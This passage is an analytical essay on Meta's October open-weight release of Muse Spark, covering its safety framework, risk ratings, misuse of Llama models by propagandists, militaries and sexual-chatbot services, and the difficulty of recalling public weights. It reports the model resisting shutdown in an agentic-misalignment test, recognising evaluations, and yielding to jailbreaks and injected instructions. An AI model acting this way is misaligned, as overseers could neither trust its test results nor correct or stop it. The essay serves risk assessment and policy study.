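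In April, Meta concluded that Muse Spark might help people carry out chemical or biological attacks if it had no safeguards. Meta put the model into Meta AI because it considered the safeguards sufficient, but some of them work only on Meta's servers. Anyone judging the October release therefore needs to know what limits the danger from copies Meta doesn't control.

### How Meta turns a risk rating into a release decision

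Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The first version dates from February 2025. Version 2 is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. For each, Meta describes threat scenarios, or ways a catastrophe could happen. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work.

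Meta usually first tests a version of the model without safeguards. Testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it tools or training it not to refuse. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk then rate the model's risk as critical, high, or at most moderate. If the rating is high or critical, Meta must add safeguards, check that they work, and assess the risk that remains. It may release the model only if the remaining risk is at most moderate.

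The rules for hacking are the most specific. Meta starts with simple challenges and measures how likely the model is to solve each one within ten attempts. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 75 percent when p is only 13 percent. A model that gets to 75 percent in any category of challenge counts as high risk until Meta has tested it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off an alarm. A model can therefore trigger the harder tests even if it fails most of the time.

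Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads the development of its models and approves their release. The director of alignment and risk runs the assessments under Wang's supervision. Meta's board oversees compliance in general. Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches of the framework, but Wang is among those who receive the reports. Version 2 of the framework makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but nobody outside Meta has to agree to that decision.

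### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Version 2 changed what Meta does about each rating, according to the framework's own change log.

| Risk rating | Measure in February 2025 | Measure in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta calls safeguards "mitigations". Even after a critical rating, Meta no longer has to stop development if it judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels".

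Meta also changed its main test for giving a model a high or critical rating. In 2025 the test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. In version 2 the test is whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning be a material factor. Suppose five companies' models could each help an amateur through the same difficult step in making a toxin. None of them uniquely enables the attack, since the amateur could use any of the other four, but each may contribute substantially.

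Version 2 is therefore stricter about which models count as dangerous but more lenient about what Meta may do with them. The timing looks bad, because Meta dropped "Do not release" one day before it released a model that it rated high risk without safeguards. But the old rules might not have blocked Muse Spark's release. Its chemistry and biology scores were mostly close to rival models' scores, so Meta could have argued that the model didn't uniquely enable anything.

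Meta could also have argued that the old framework did not apply to Muse Spark, because it covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Llama 4 did not clearly meet that condition either, which may be why Meta's announcement of it never mentioned the framework. Version 2 also covers any model that is probably as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

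Meta is inconsistent about what it compares a model with. The framework covers a catastrophe only if people could not already cause it, at the same scale or cost, "without access to general-purpose AI". On that baseline, Meta can't excuse a dangerous model because others are just as dangerous. But its definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models, so a new model shows uplift only if it helps more than those models do. This measures marginal risk, which makes open releases easier to justify each time another company publishes a stronger model.

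### How the rules differ for an open model

Meta's tests depend on how it plans to release a model. For a hosted model, it assumes that attackers can send any prompt, including automated attempts to get around the safeguards. For an open model, it must also consider attackers who can train the model further. Before releasing weights, Meta is supposed to train the model on the dangerous subject itself and see how capable it can become. The same rules apply to a hosted model that customers can fine-tune. These rules partly answer Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 objection to Zuckerberg that users can train away an open model's safeguards.

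Meta may also consider how much misuse would cost, including the price of computing power and laboratory access. This could favor releasing a very large model, since few people can afford to fine-tune one. But this cost is a weak defense, because one well-equipped person can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

A high rating also requires Meta to tighten access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering. Guarding the weights is pointless if anyone can download them, so opening such a model makes sense only if the safeguards are built into the weights and hard to remove, or if Meta has good reason to lower the original rating.

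### Muse Spark's ratings in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model's release. It is more than 150 pages long, whereas the Llama 4 announcement had no results on dangerous capabilities.

Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and as moderate or lower after them. It gave the high rating as a precaution, because it had not shown that the model would help an attacker but could not rule this out given the model's scores. The tests covered scientific knowledge, advice on failed laboratory experiments, and the obstacles that someone planning an attack would have to overcome. For the tests on obstacles, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that its summary does not name.

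| Obstacles to an attack | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Higher scores mean greater capability. Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on operational execution, so an attacker who couldn't get Muse Spark's weights already had an alternative almost as good. This is the report's best evidence that opening Muse Spark would add little risk. It does not cover chemical threats, where Muse Spark scored higher than all three.

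Meta rated the hacking risk from Muse Spark as moderate or lower even before safeguards. The model solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, with a single attempt at each, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of ten attack scenarios that were more complex than the puzzles.

The rating for loss of control was also moderate or lower, but Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on a test of agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own may, for example, resist being shut down. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Muse Spark's score was just below 50 percent, which the framework gives as an example of the highest acceptable score.

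Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found an effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which involved dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. Meta admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behavior alone cannot rule this out.

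### Which safeguards would not travel with the weights

Meta's April conclusion applied to "Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI". Meta reduced the chemical and biological risk by having the model refuse dangerous requests, using other systems to detect and deter people who keep making them, and monitoring users' behavior over long periods for signs that someone may be planning an attack.

Meta's detection and monitoring would not cover private copies of an openly released model. Someone who asks Meta AI a series of innocent-looking questions about a pathogen over several weeks might attract attention, but could ask a private copy the same questions without Meta knowing.

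Refusals are harder to judge because they can come from the model's training or from a separate filter. On BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4. The framework's example of an acceptable score is 80 percent. But Meta tested the deployed system, so the 98 percent figure does not show how well the weights would do alone.

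A different result suggests that the model itself can provide most of the protection. Prompts designed to obtain help with hacking succeeded 9 percent of the time against Muse Spark and 8.2 percent against Meta AI, the full product, so removing the product's extra defenses made little difference in this area. But the test used only prompts and did not cover fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Meta also found Muse Spark weaker in another prompt-only test, in which an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns of conversation. It obtained forbidden content 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

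In April, Meta also set aside some weaknesses it found when testing Muse Spark as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The model went along with 26 percent of harmful tasks in a benchmark called AgentHarm, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5.4. In another test, instructions hidden in the material it was reading took control of it 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent or less for the three rival models. Meta called these results a baseline for the future, since most of the attacks required tools that Meta AI did not let users connect. Meta can't restrict an open model this way, because whoever downloads it chooses which tools to connect.

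### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's August essay

In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. TechCentral.ie describes Glimmer as derived from Muse Spark.

Opening Glimmer was much easier to justify under the framework, which may not apply to it. Training a model with 30 billion parameters would take 10²⁶ operations only if Meta used more than 550 trillion tokens, about 18 times the amount of text it reported for Llama 4. Glimmer would therefore count as a frontier model only if it were unusually capable in one of the dangerous subjects. That is unlikely for a model small enough to run on a laptop, but it is possible because distillation can transfer much of a larger model's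 ability.

Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as reported in Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta opened the model more than nine weeks later.

The same day, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that the safest way to develop superintelligence is to keep power balanced. He was surprised that so many AI developers talk about doom, and asked why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He called the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can keep people safe "inherently problematic", since hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked in the past. Fortune (2026) took this as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay also presented American open models as an answer to the Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

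Much of this repeats Zuckerberg's case from 2024, but this time he said more about how to handle dangerous models. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), a Greek summary of the essay, reports that he wants AI companies to give the government intermediate versions of their models during training, along with technical staff to help find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This suits open models well because attackers and defenders have the same model once the weights are public, so defenders need a head start before the release.

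For chemical and biological weapons, he wants policy to focus on the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and on developing treatments faster. Controls on materials work no matter which model an attacker uses or whether its safeguards are still in place. But they depend on governments and suppliers, and Meta can release a model long before they are ready. The essay's proposals would better support an open release if Meta waited for them to be in place first.

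Zuckerberg also said that Meta was planning independent oversight of its decisions about releasing models. Depending on its powers, this oversight could correct the main weakness in version 2's approval process, which is that the person in charge of building the models also approves them.

His argument about power is hard to reconcile with Meta's own practice. If a balance of power requires people outside a few companies to have the strongest AI, releasing a second-best model achieves only part of it. Meta could reply that a model slightly behind the frontier is enough to prevent dependence on any one company, and that waiting a few months before opening a model gives defenders time to prepare. That position is sensible and close to OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, but by taking it Meta would concede that some models are too dangerous to share at first.

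### Muse Wonder stays closed

Two months after the essay, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called them the company's most capable models. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, and subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming product, could use both models. Wonder Full scored 56 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

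Muse Wonder's chemical and biological risk rating followed the same pattern as Muse Spark's. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out high risk without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a full report soon, with more safety evaluations.

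Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie, relaying a Bloomberg report. The first reason concerns safety and the second may be commercial, and Meta's ratings don't show how much each mattered. Muse Spark and Muse Wonder both reached the high category before safeguards, yet Meta opened a version of Muse Spark but not of Muse Wonder. The rating alone doesn't explain that choice, though the category is broad enough that Muse Wonder could be considerably more dangerous than Muse Spark.

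According to TechCentral.ie, Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret. People could pay to use Muse Wonder, so it was not secret, but the same is true of most of the competitors' models.

### The October release

The open model, Muse Spark Open, is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and it can take in a million tokens at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said it was built for coding and agentic work. The model has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs about a tenth as much computation per token.

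Size is less of a barrier than it was for earlier Llama models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which leaves about 200 for other uses. The two computers are expensive, but a small company could run them on a desk. People who can't afford them can use the model through several hosting companies.

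Mint reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models and run them independently. Meta also said the model had passed release criteria based on its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The company described the safeguards as "strong" in a blog post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

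Extra safety training helps less against people who fine-tune the model, and Meta made fine-tuning easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model, including with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Developers need such tools to adapt the model for legitimate uses, and withholding them would not have prevented fine-tuning. But their release makes it even more important to test modified copies.

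### What would justify opening the model

In version 2 of the framework, Meta promises to update a safety report promptly when circumstances change its earlier assessment, and gives the move from a closed deployment to an open release as an example. The April report can't replace that update, because it assessed an earlier version of the model inside Meta AI. If the framework Meta cited in October is version 2 under a new name, the promise applies to Muse Spark Open.

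Such an update would be most useful if it compared the model before and after hostile fine-tuning. Meta could report how often the released weights, run without filters, refuse requests about biological weapons before and after someone trains them to comply. It could also train a copy on dangerous chemistry and biology, as version 2 requires, and compare it with open models given the same training. If the modified Muse Spark were no more useful to an attacker than those models, Meta would have a good case that the marginal risk was low.

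A model might also pass because its developers left dangerous material out of its training data or removed knowledge of it afterwards. This would protect an open model better than refusals do, but an attacker could still try to teach it the material, so the tests need to include further training as well as clever prompts.

Marginal risk seems the most likely explanation for the change between April and October. In Meta's own April results, an existing open model came close to Muse Spark, and Chinese developers have since released strong models such as Kimi K3. Extra safety training alone is a less convincing reason, given how cheaply researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2. If Meta did rely on marginal risk, it should say which baseline it used. Under the framework's rule about catastrophes that are impossible without general-purpose AI, the models already available would not count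 in Meta's favor, while a comparison with those models might make Muse Spark Open look almost harmless.

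## Recorded misuse of Llama models

When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, CyberScoop warned that people could easily use it to write spam and disinformation, and perhaps, after some fine-tuning, malware or instructions for explosives. Since then, journalists and researchers have linked Llama models to sexual chatbots, Chinese military research and a Russian network of fake news sites.

Some of these links are much firmer than others. The table starts with cases in which the people involved named the model themselves, and ends with criminal services that use "uncensored" models, which are open models altered to rarely refuse requests.

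| Case | Reported | Evidence that the model was Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT and other Chinese military research | November 2024 | The researchers named it in their own papers |
| Chub AI, Allie and other sexual chatbots | June 2023 and January 2024 | The creators named it to reporters |
| CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites | September 2025 | The operator mentioned a Llama model; investigators guessed which one |
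| Abusive roleplay on exposed private servers | 2025 | The names of some models suggest Llama |
| Uncensored models behind criminal services | August 2025 | None for Llama in particular |

### Sexual and hateful chatbots

In June 2023 the Washington Post reported that someone had used LLaMA to build Allie, a sexual chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old woman. Harrison Dupré wrote in *People Are Using Meta's New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots* that Allie would take part in fantasies of rape and abuse. Its anonymous creator called it a safe outlet because the roleplay involved no other people.

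Allie's persona was an adult, but six months later Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, reported sexual roleplay involving children on Chub AI, a site where users write characters for others to chat with. Chub offered more than 500 such scenarios, all in text. It had opened in March 2023 as a catalog of characters, and in July it added its own chat service, built on Llama 2 and starting at $5 a month. The founder, who goes by Lore, claimed more than $1 million in annualized revenue and said he did not moderate the scenarios users submitted.

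The creators of seven other services, including Allie, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models. Three of the seven services, Janitor AI, Venus AI and DreamGF, also made it easy to start sexual roleplay with child characters. That doesn't prove that Llama generated those conversations, since a service can switch between models.

These businesses could have used hosted models, and some did. Janitor AI's founder considered GPT-4 the best model for companions if prompted correctly. But OpenAI could ban customers, and an executive at another chatbot company described small services as playing "Whac-a-Mole" with it. Chub's homepage advertised to people OpenAI had banned. Earlier open models carried no such risk, but they were worse, and Allie's creator called the jump to LLaMA "huge". In 2023, then, Meta's models were fairly good and no supplier could cut them off, a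 combination these services could hardly find elsewhere. Two years later they could have used Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

Meta's terms prohibited the child roleplay. A spokesperson said the company could revoke developers' licenses and report them to law enforcement, but gave Weiss and Sternlicht no example of Meta acting against a violator. Three academics told them that US law would probably be hard to apply to private text roleplay that involves no real people.

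Experts also disagreed about the harm. Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai in New York, thought such chatbots might protect real children by giving some people a substitute, though he said it was too soon for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, who studies online child abuse at the University of New Haven, feared the chatbots would lower the barrier to real abuse.

On 4chan, where LLaMA had leaked, users made hateful chatbots. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism online, described users sharing customized models and claiming to have bypassed LLaMA's protections against xenophobic text. LLaMA was only a base model, so it had few protections to bypass. Other users built similar bots with other public AI tools, so LLaMA was convenient but not essential.

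### ChatBIT and other Chinese military research

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article published in November, reported that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers designed the model, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. They did not say whether it had entered service.

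The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identifies the rival as Vicuna-13B, itself built on LLaMA, and the 90 percent figure was a claim about Vicuna's general ability. The researchers compared the two with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning on military dialogue teaches a model the expected vocabulary, so it can raise these scores without making the model much better at analyzing intelligence. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory where Vicuna gave a wrong description, but ChatBIT's developers chose that example.

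It is also unclear which Llama model they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. Cheung also mentions Llama 2 but cites the first model's paper and its 1 trillion training tokens. Mobile World Live calls it "Llama 13B", as does the version of the Reuters story quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024). The first LLaMA seems more likely. If so, ChatBIT was built on a model that Meta had released only to approved researchers, and it is better evidence of the weakness of that restriction than of the effects of the open releases that followed.

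Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of its models by China's army was "unauthorized". Joelle Pineau, also of Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But fine-tuning takes far less data than initial training, and the Stanford team had made Alpaca with about half as many examples.

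A Meta spokesperson made a better argument to Gizmodo, calling one outdated American model "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models just as fast. Later events support this. China's army very likely adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. The Decoder, citing a later Reuters investigation, reports that several of the army's procurement documents mention DeepSeek and one mentions Qwen. Chinese researchers had complained that Llama's training data contained too little Chinese text, a problem they could avoid by using a Chinese model.

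Other military projects are easier to tie to Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defense company, used it in simulated air combat to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score, which measures success in the simulation, by about 25 to 31 percent. That doesn't show that the method would work against real radar. Researchers at Norinco, a Chinese arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police researchers studied Llama for summarizing incident reports and sifting through social media posts and surveillance transcripts.

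### CopyCop's fake news sites

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that aims to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The network set up more than 300 sites in 2025 by September, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages it had not used before.

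Most of the sites' articles are real news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. These make a site look like a working newspaper. The rest are invented scandals, often supported by deepfake videos or fake whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers then spread on social media. Llama seems to have been used mainly for the rewritten stories. Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, 29 had published only rewritten news.

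Dougan supplied much of the evidence that the model was Llama. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In a television interview, he showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One site also published an article containing a stray reply from the model, which gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The closest cutoff for a Llama 3 model is March 2023, but models often misstate their cutoffs. Recorded Future named two uncensored Llama 3 variants with 8 billion parameters as the likely candidates because they were the most popular of their kind. The evidence that the model was some version of Llama is good, but popularity is a weak reason to settle on either variant.

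In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization that works with Dougan. A GRU officer had directed its operations against the 2024 US election, according to the Treasury announcement reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the center ran its own AI server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. The GRU helped pay for the server, its maintenance and the rent on the apartment that housed it.

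CopyCop could rewrite news without Llama 3. It was already using language models to do so in early March 2024, over a month before Meta released Llama 3, according to Recorded Future's *ロシアとつながりのあるCopyCopは、LLMを使用して影響力のあるコンテンツを大規模に武器化しています* (2024), the Japanese version of its first report on the network. Running its own model also had a drawback, because uncensored models can be worse at following instructions. CopyCop's model sometimes produced a request for clarification, which the network published as news.

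### Abusive roleplay on exposed servers

UpGuard (2025), a security company, came across abusive roleplay while studying llama.cpp, the program that had let people run LLaMA on ordinary computers. If the owner of a llama.cpp server sets it up carelessly, anyone on the internet can read what its users type. In March 2025 UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers online at any given time and could read prompts on 117 of them. Most of the 117 showed only a standard test question or nothing at all, but three were running long sexual roleplays.

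UpGuard checked the two busiest of these once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved children, with characters as young as seven.

The connection to Llama is uncertain because llama.cpp also runs models from other developers. The three servers used models called Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b. The third name suggests a mixture of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Meta never released a 72-billion-parameter Llama, but Alibaba has released Qwen models of that size. UpGuard does not say which two servers it recorded, but at least one must have been running a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of Llama 3.3 and the largest Llama 2. A Llama derivative therefore probably wrote some of this material. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI, lists LLaMA as an alleged system and Meta as an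 alleged developer.

Whoever ran these servers could have used a commercial roleplay site, as Chub's customers did. A private server offered more secrecy, since no company would see the conversations unless the owner left them exposed.

### Fraud, malware and weapons

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research reporting that criminals increasingly build their services on uncensored open models. The study tried to find such models among the huge number on Hugging Face by tracing how they were related. Tracing them is difficult because people fine-tune models, merge several into one, compress them, and train new ones on their outputs. A model sold to scammers might descend partly from Llama and partly from something else, and have a name that doesn't reveal either source.

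Scammers also have many substitutes for Llama. They can run another developer's open model, or hide their purpose when using a hosted one, since a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real. Skill matters more for malware, so criminals writing it have more reason to want the strongest model available, which has usually been a hosted one.

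Meta's uplift study found no significant benefit for people planning a chemical or biological attack with Llama 3, but an experiment cannot show what anyone has tried in private. If someone carried out an attack, investigators would probably search the attacker's computers and might find the model. They would be much less likely to learn of a plan that someone worked on with a private copy and then abandoned.

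### Why the count is hard to read

Most of these cases became public because the people responsible talked about them or made a mistake. ChatBIT's developers published a paper, the chatbot companies gave interviews, Dougan showed his script on television, and the owners of the exposed servers set them up badly. The record may therefore omit users who kept quiet and configured their servers properly.

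OpenAI and other hosting companies report some of the abuse they detect, while nobody monitors private copies of Llama. Comparing the number of public cases would therefore make open models seem safer than they are.

Suppose that N people misuse a model and each has a probability d of being discovered. The expected number of reported cases is then

N × d

Five reports of misuse could mean that ten people misused a model and each had a 50 percent chance of being discovered, or that 5,000 people did and each had a one in a thousand chance. For Llama, both the number of misusers and their chance of discovery are unknown. That chance also depends on the kind of misuse. Researchers can find propaganda because it needs an audience, while a fraudster wants each message to reach only its victim. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence about fraud than about propaganda.

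Counts of private servers differ widely. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 4,234 llama.cpp servers on the public internet on 20 April 2025, about ten times as many as UpGuard had found a month earlier. Different search methods probably explain most of the gap. Most private use presumably takes place on computers that can't be reached from the internet, which neither count includes.

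The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of the amount of harm, because one entry can cover one chatbot or a whole industry. The sourcing can also be thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, about sexual chatbots built on LLaMA, relies on a single article, which retells the Washington Post's report.

### Applying the marginal-risk framework to CopyCop

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open models. It asks an analyst to

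1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. estimate the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the defenses that already exist against it;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people can defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

When they reviewed earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research was not good enough to establish how much risk open models added.

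CopyCop, a state-backed network that fills fake news sites with rewritten articles, is a good test case because its activity before Llama 3 provides a baseline. The existing risk was considerable, since CopyCop was already using language models to do this in March 2024, and the deepfakes and influencers that drew it the most attention did not depend on Llama.

Researchers could already expose the sites, social networks could limit their spread, and AI companies could close the network's accounts. Self-hosting a model prevents only the last of these. Recorded Future considered the network's improvements in method "marginal" overall, and listed the use of open models among them. The number of sites grew quickly, but registering a site and copying a template takes little AI, so Llama may have had little to do with that growth. Llama mainly protected the network from being cut off by an AI supplier.

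That addition is fairly easy to defend against, because the sites have to be public to have any effect. Blocking or exposing a site works the same way whichever model wrote its articles, and the model's stray replies helped investigators identify the sites.

The biggest uncertainty is what CopyCop would have done without Llama. It could probably have switched to another open model, in which case Meta's decision to release Llama made almost no difference. But the same argument would excuse every other developer of an open model. If no company had released a capable one, CopyCop would have had to keep finding hosted accounts or rely on a Russian model. Llama 3 alone added little risk, and open models as a group added more, though still a modest amount for this kind of propaganda.

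Meta's models probably made it easier to create the sexual chatbots of 2023. The chatbots' creators said that earlier open models were much worse and that OpenAI kept banning services like theirs.

### Official assessments in 2024 and 2026

The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used marginal risk as its main standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks grew. This was reasonable when the reports on ChatBIT and on CopyCop's use of Llama had not yet appeared. But waiting for evidence works badly where misuse leaves little of it, so the government would have had to look for it actively, for example by testing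 models itself.

A more current assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that open-weight models benefit researchers and people with fewer resources. It also finds that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, because nobody can recall them once they are released, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where no one is monitoring. The report makes no policy recommendations.

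## What can be corrected after weights are public

Iterative deployment means releasing a model before all its risks are known and expecting to correct what goes wrong. Correction can involve up to five steps: detecting a problem, restricting what people can do with the model, patching the fault, withdrawing the model if a patch isn't enough, and eventually replacing it with a better one. The developer of a hosted model can do all of this on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer needs their cooperation for most of these steps.

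### Detecting and restricting misuse

Meta can monitor what people ask Muse Spark, which it hosts. It could not monitor what people asked ChatBIT, the Chinese military model built on Llama, and outsiders learned of that project from the researchers' own paper.

Developers of open models can look for indirect signs of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests studying how people abuse similar hosted models, since people with private copies may be trying the same things. Meta is well placed to do this because it began offering Muse Spark to outside developers through an API in July 2026. A developer can also examine the modified versions that people upload, or build a hidden fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organization Concordia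 AI and at Z.AI, which develops the open GLM models, acknowledge that these methods miss much of the misuse.

A company can restrict a hosted model simply by not offering a feature. Meta AI, for example, did not at first let Muse Spark's users connect outside tools. By July, Meta had an updated model, described in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, that outside developers could connect to their own tools. If they had abused this access, Meta could have withdrawn it.

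Meta gave up the ability to restrict who uses the model when it released Muse Spark Open in October. Any filter that runs alongside the weights is also trivial to disable, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The seven hosting services that Mint lists for the model can still restrict their own customers, but someone banned by all seven could rent a server and run the weights there.

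### Patching, withdrawing and replacing a model

When Llama 2 refused harmless requests, Meta removed the default system prompt from its sample code, but other developers had to make the same change in their own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt a fix, and products built on the model inherit its flaws.

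A fault in a model's weights is harder to correct than one in its system prompt. If Meta releases corrected weights for a Llama model, anyone who fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat that work on the new ones. The fine-tuning may also undo the correction, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

Users of an open model can fix some faults without waiting for the developer. For example, anyone running Llama 2 could delete the system prompt as soon as they noticed the problem.

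Hosted and open models differ most in whether their developers can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. Meta had the same problem with Galactica: it closed the demo within three days, but the weights stayed public.

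A developer can ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, since many people won't search for a copy elsewhere. Removal does little to stop someone determined to get the model, as Meta found after the LLaMA leak.

Replacing a hosted model moves everyone to the new version. Muse Spark 1.1 replaced the first Muse Spark in Meta AI in July 2026, and users did not have to do anything. Earlier open models, however, remain available after a new one is released, and Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer website, next to the Muse models. This is convenient for a hospital that has tested one version carefully and doesn't want it to change, but it also means that releasing a safer model does not remove an unsafe one from use.

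### Why the time in use matters

A simple calculation shows how much depends on how long people keep using a flawed model. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a flaw causes harm h each month and someone finds it after d months. The developer of a hosted model fixes it r months later, so the total harm is

h(d + r)

If the weights are public, people continue to use flawed copies for an average of T months after the discovery, and the total harm is

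h(d + T)

Let h be 1 unit of harm a month, d 3 months, r half a month and T 18 months.

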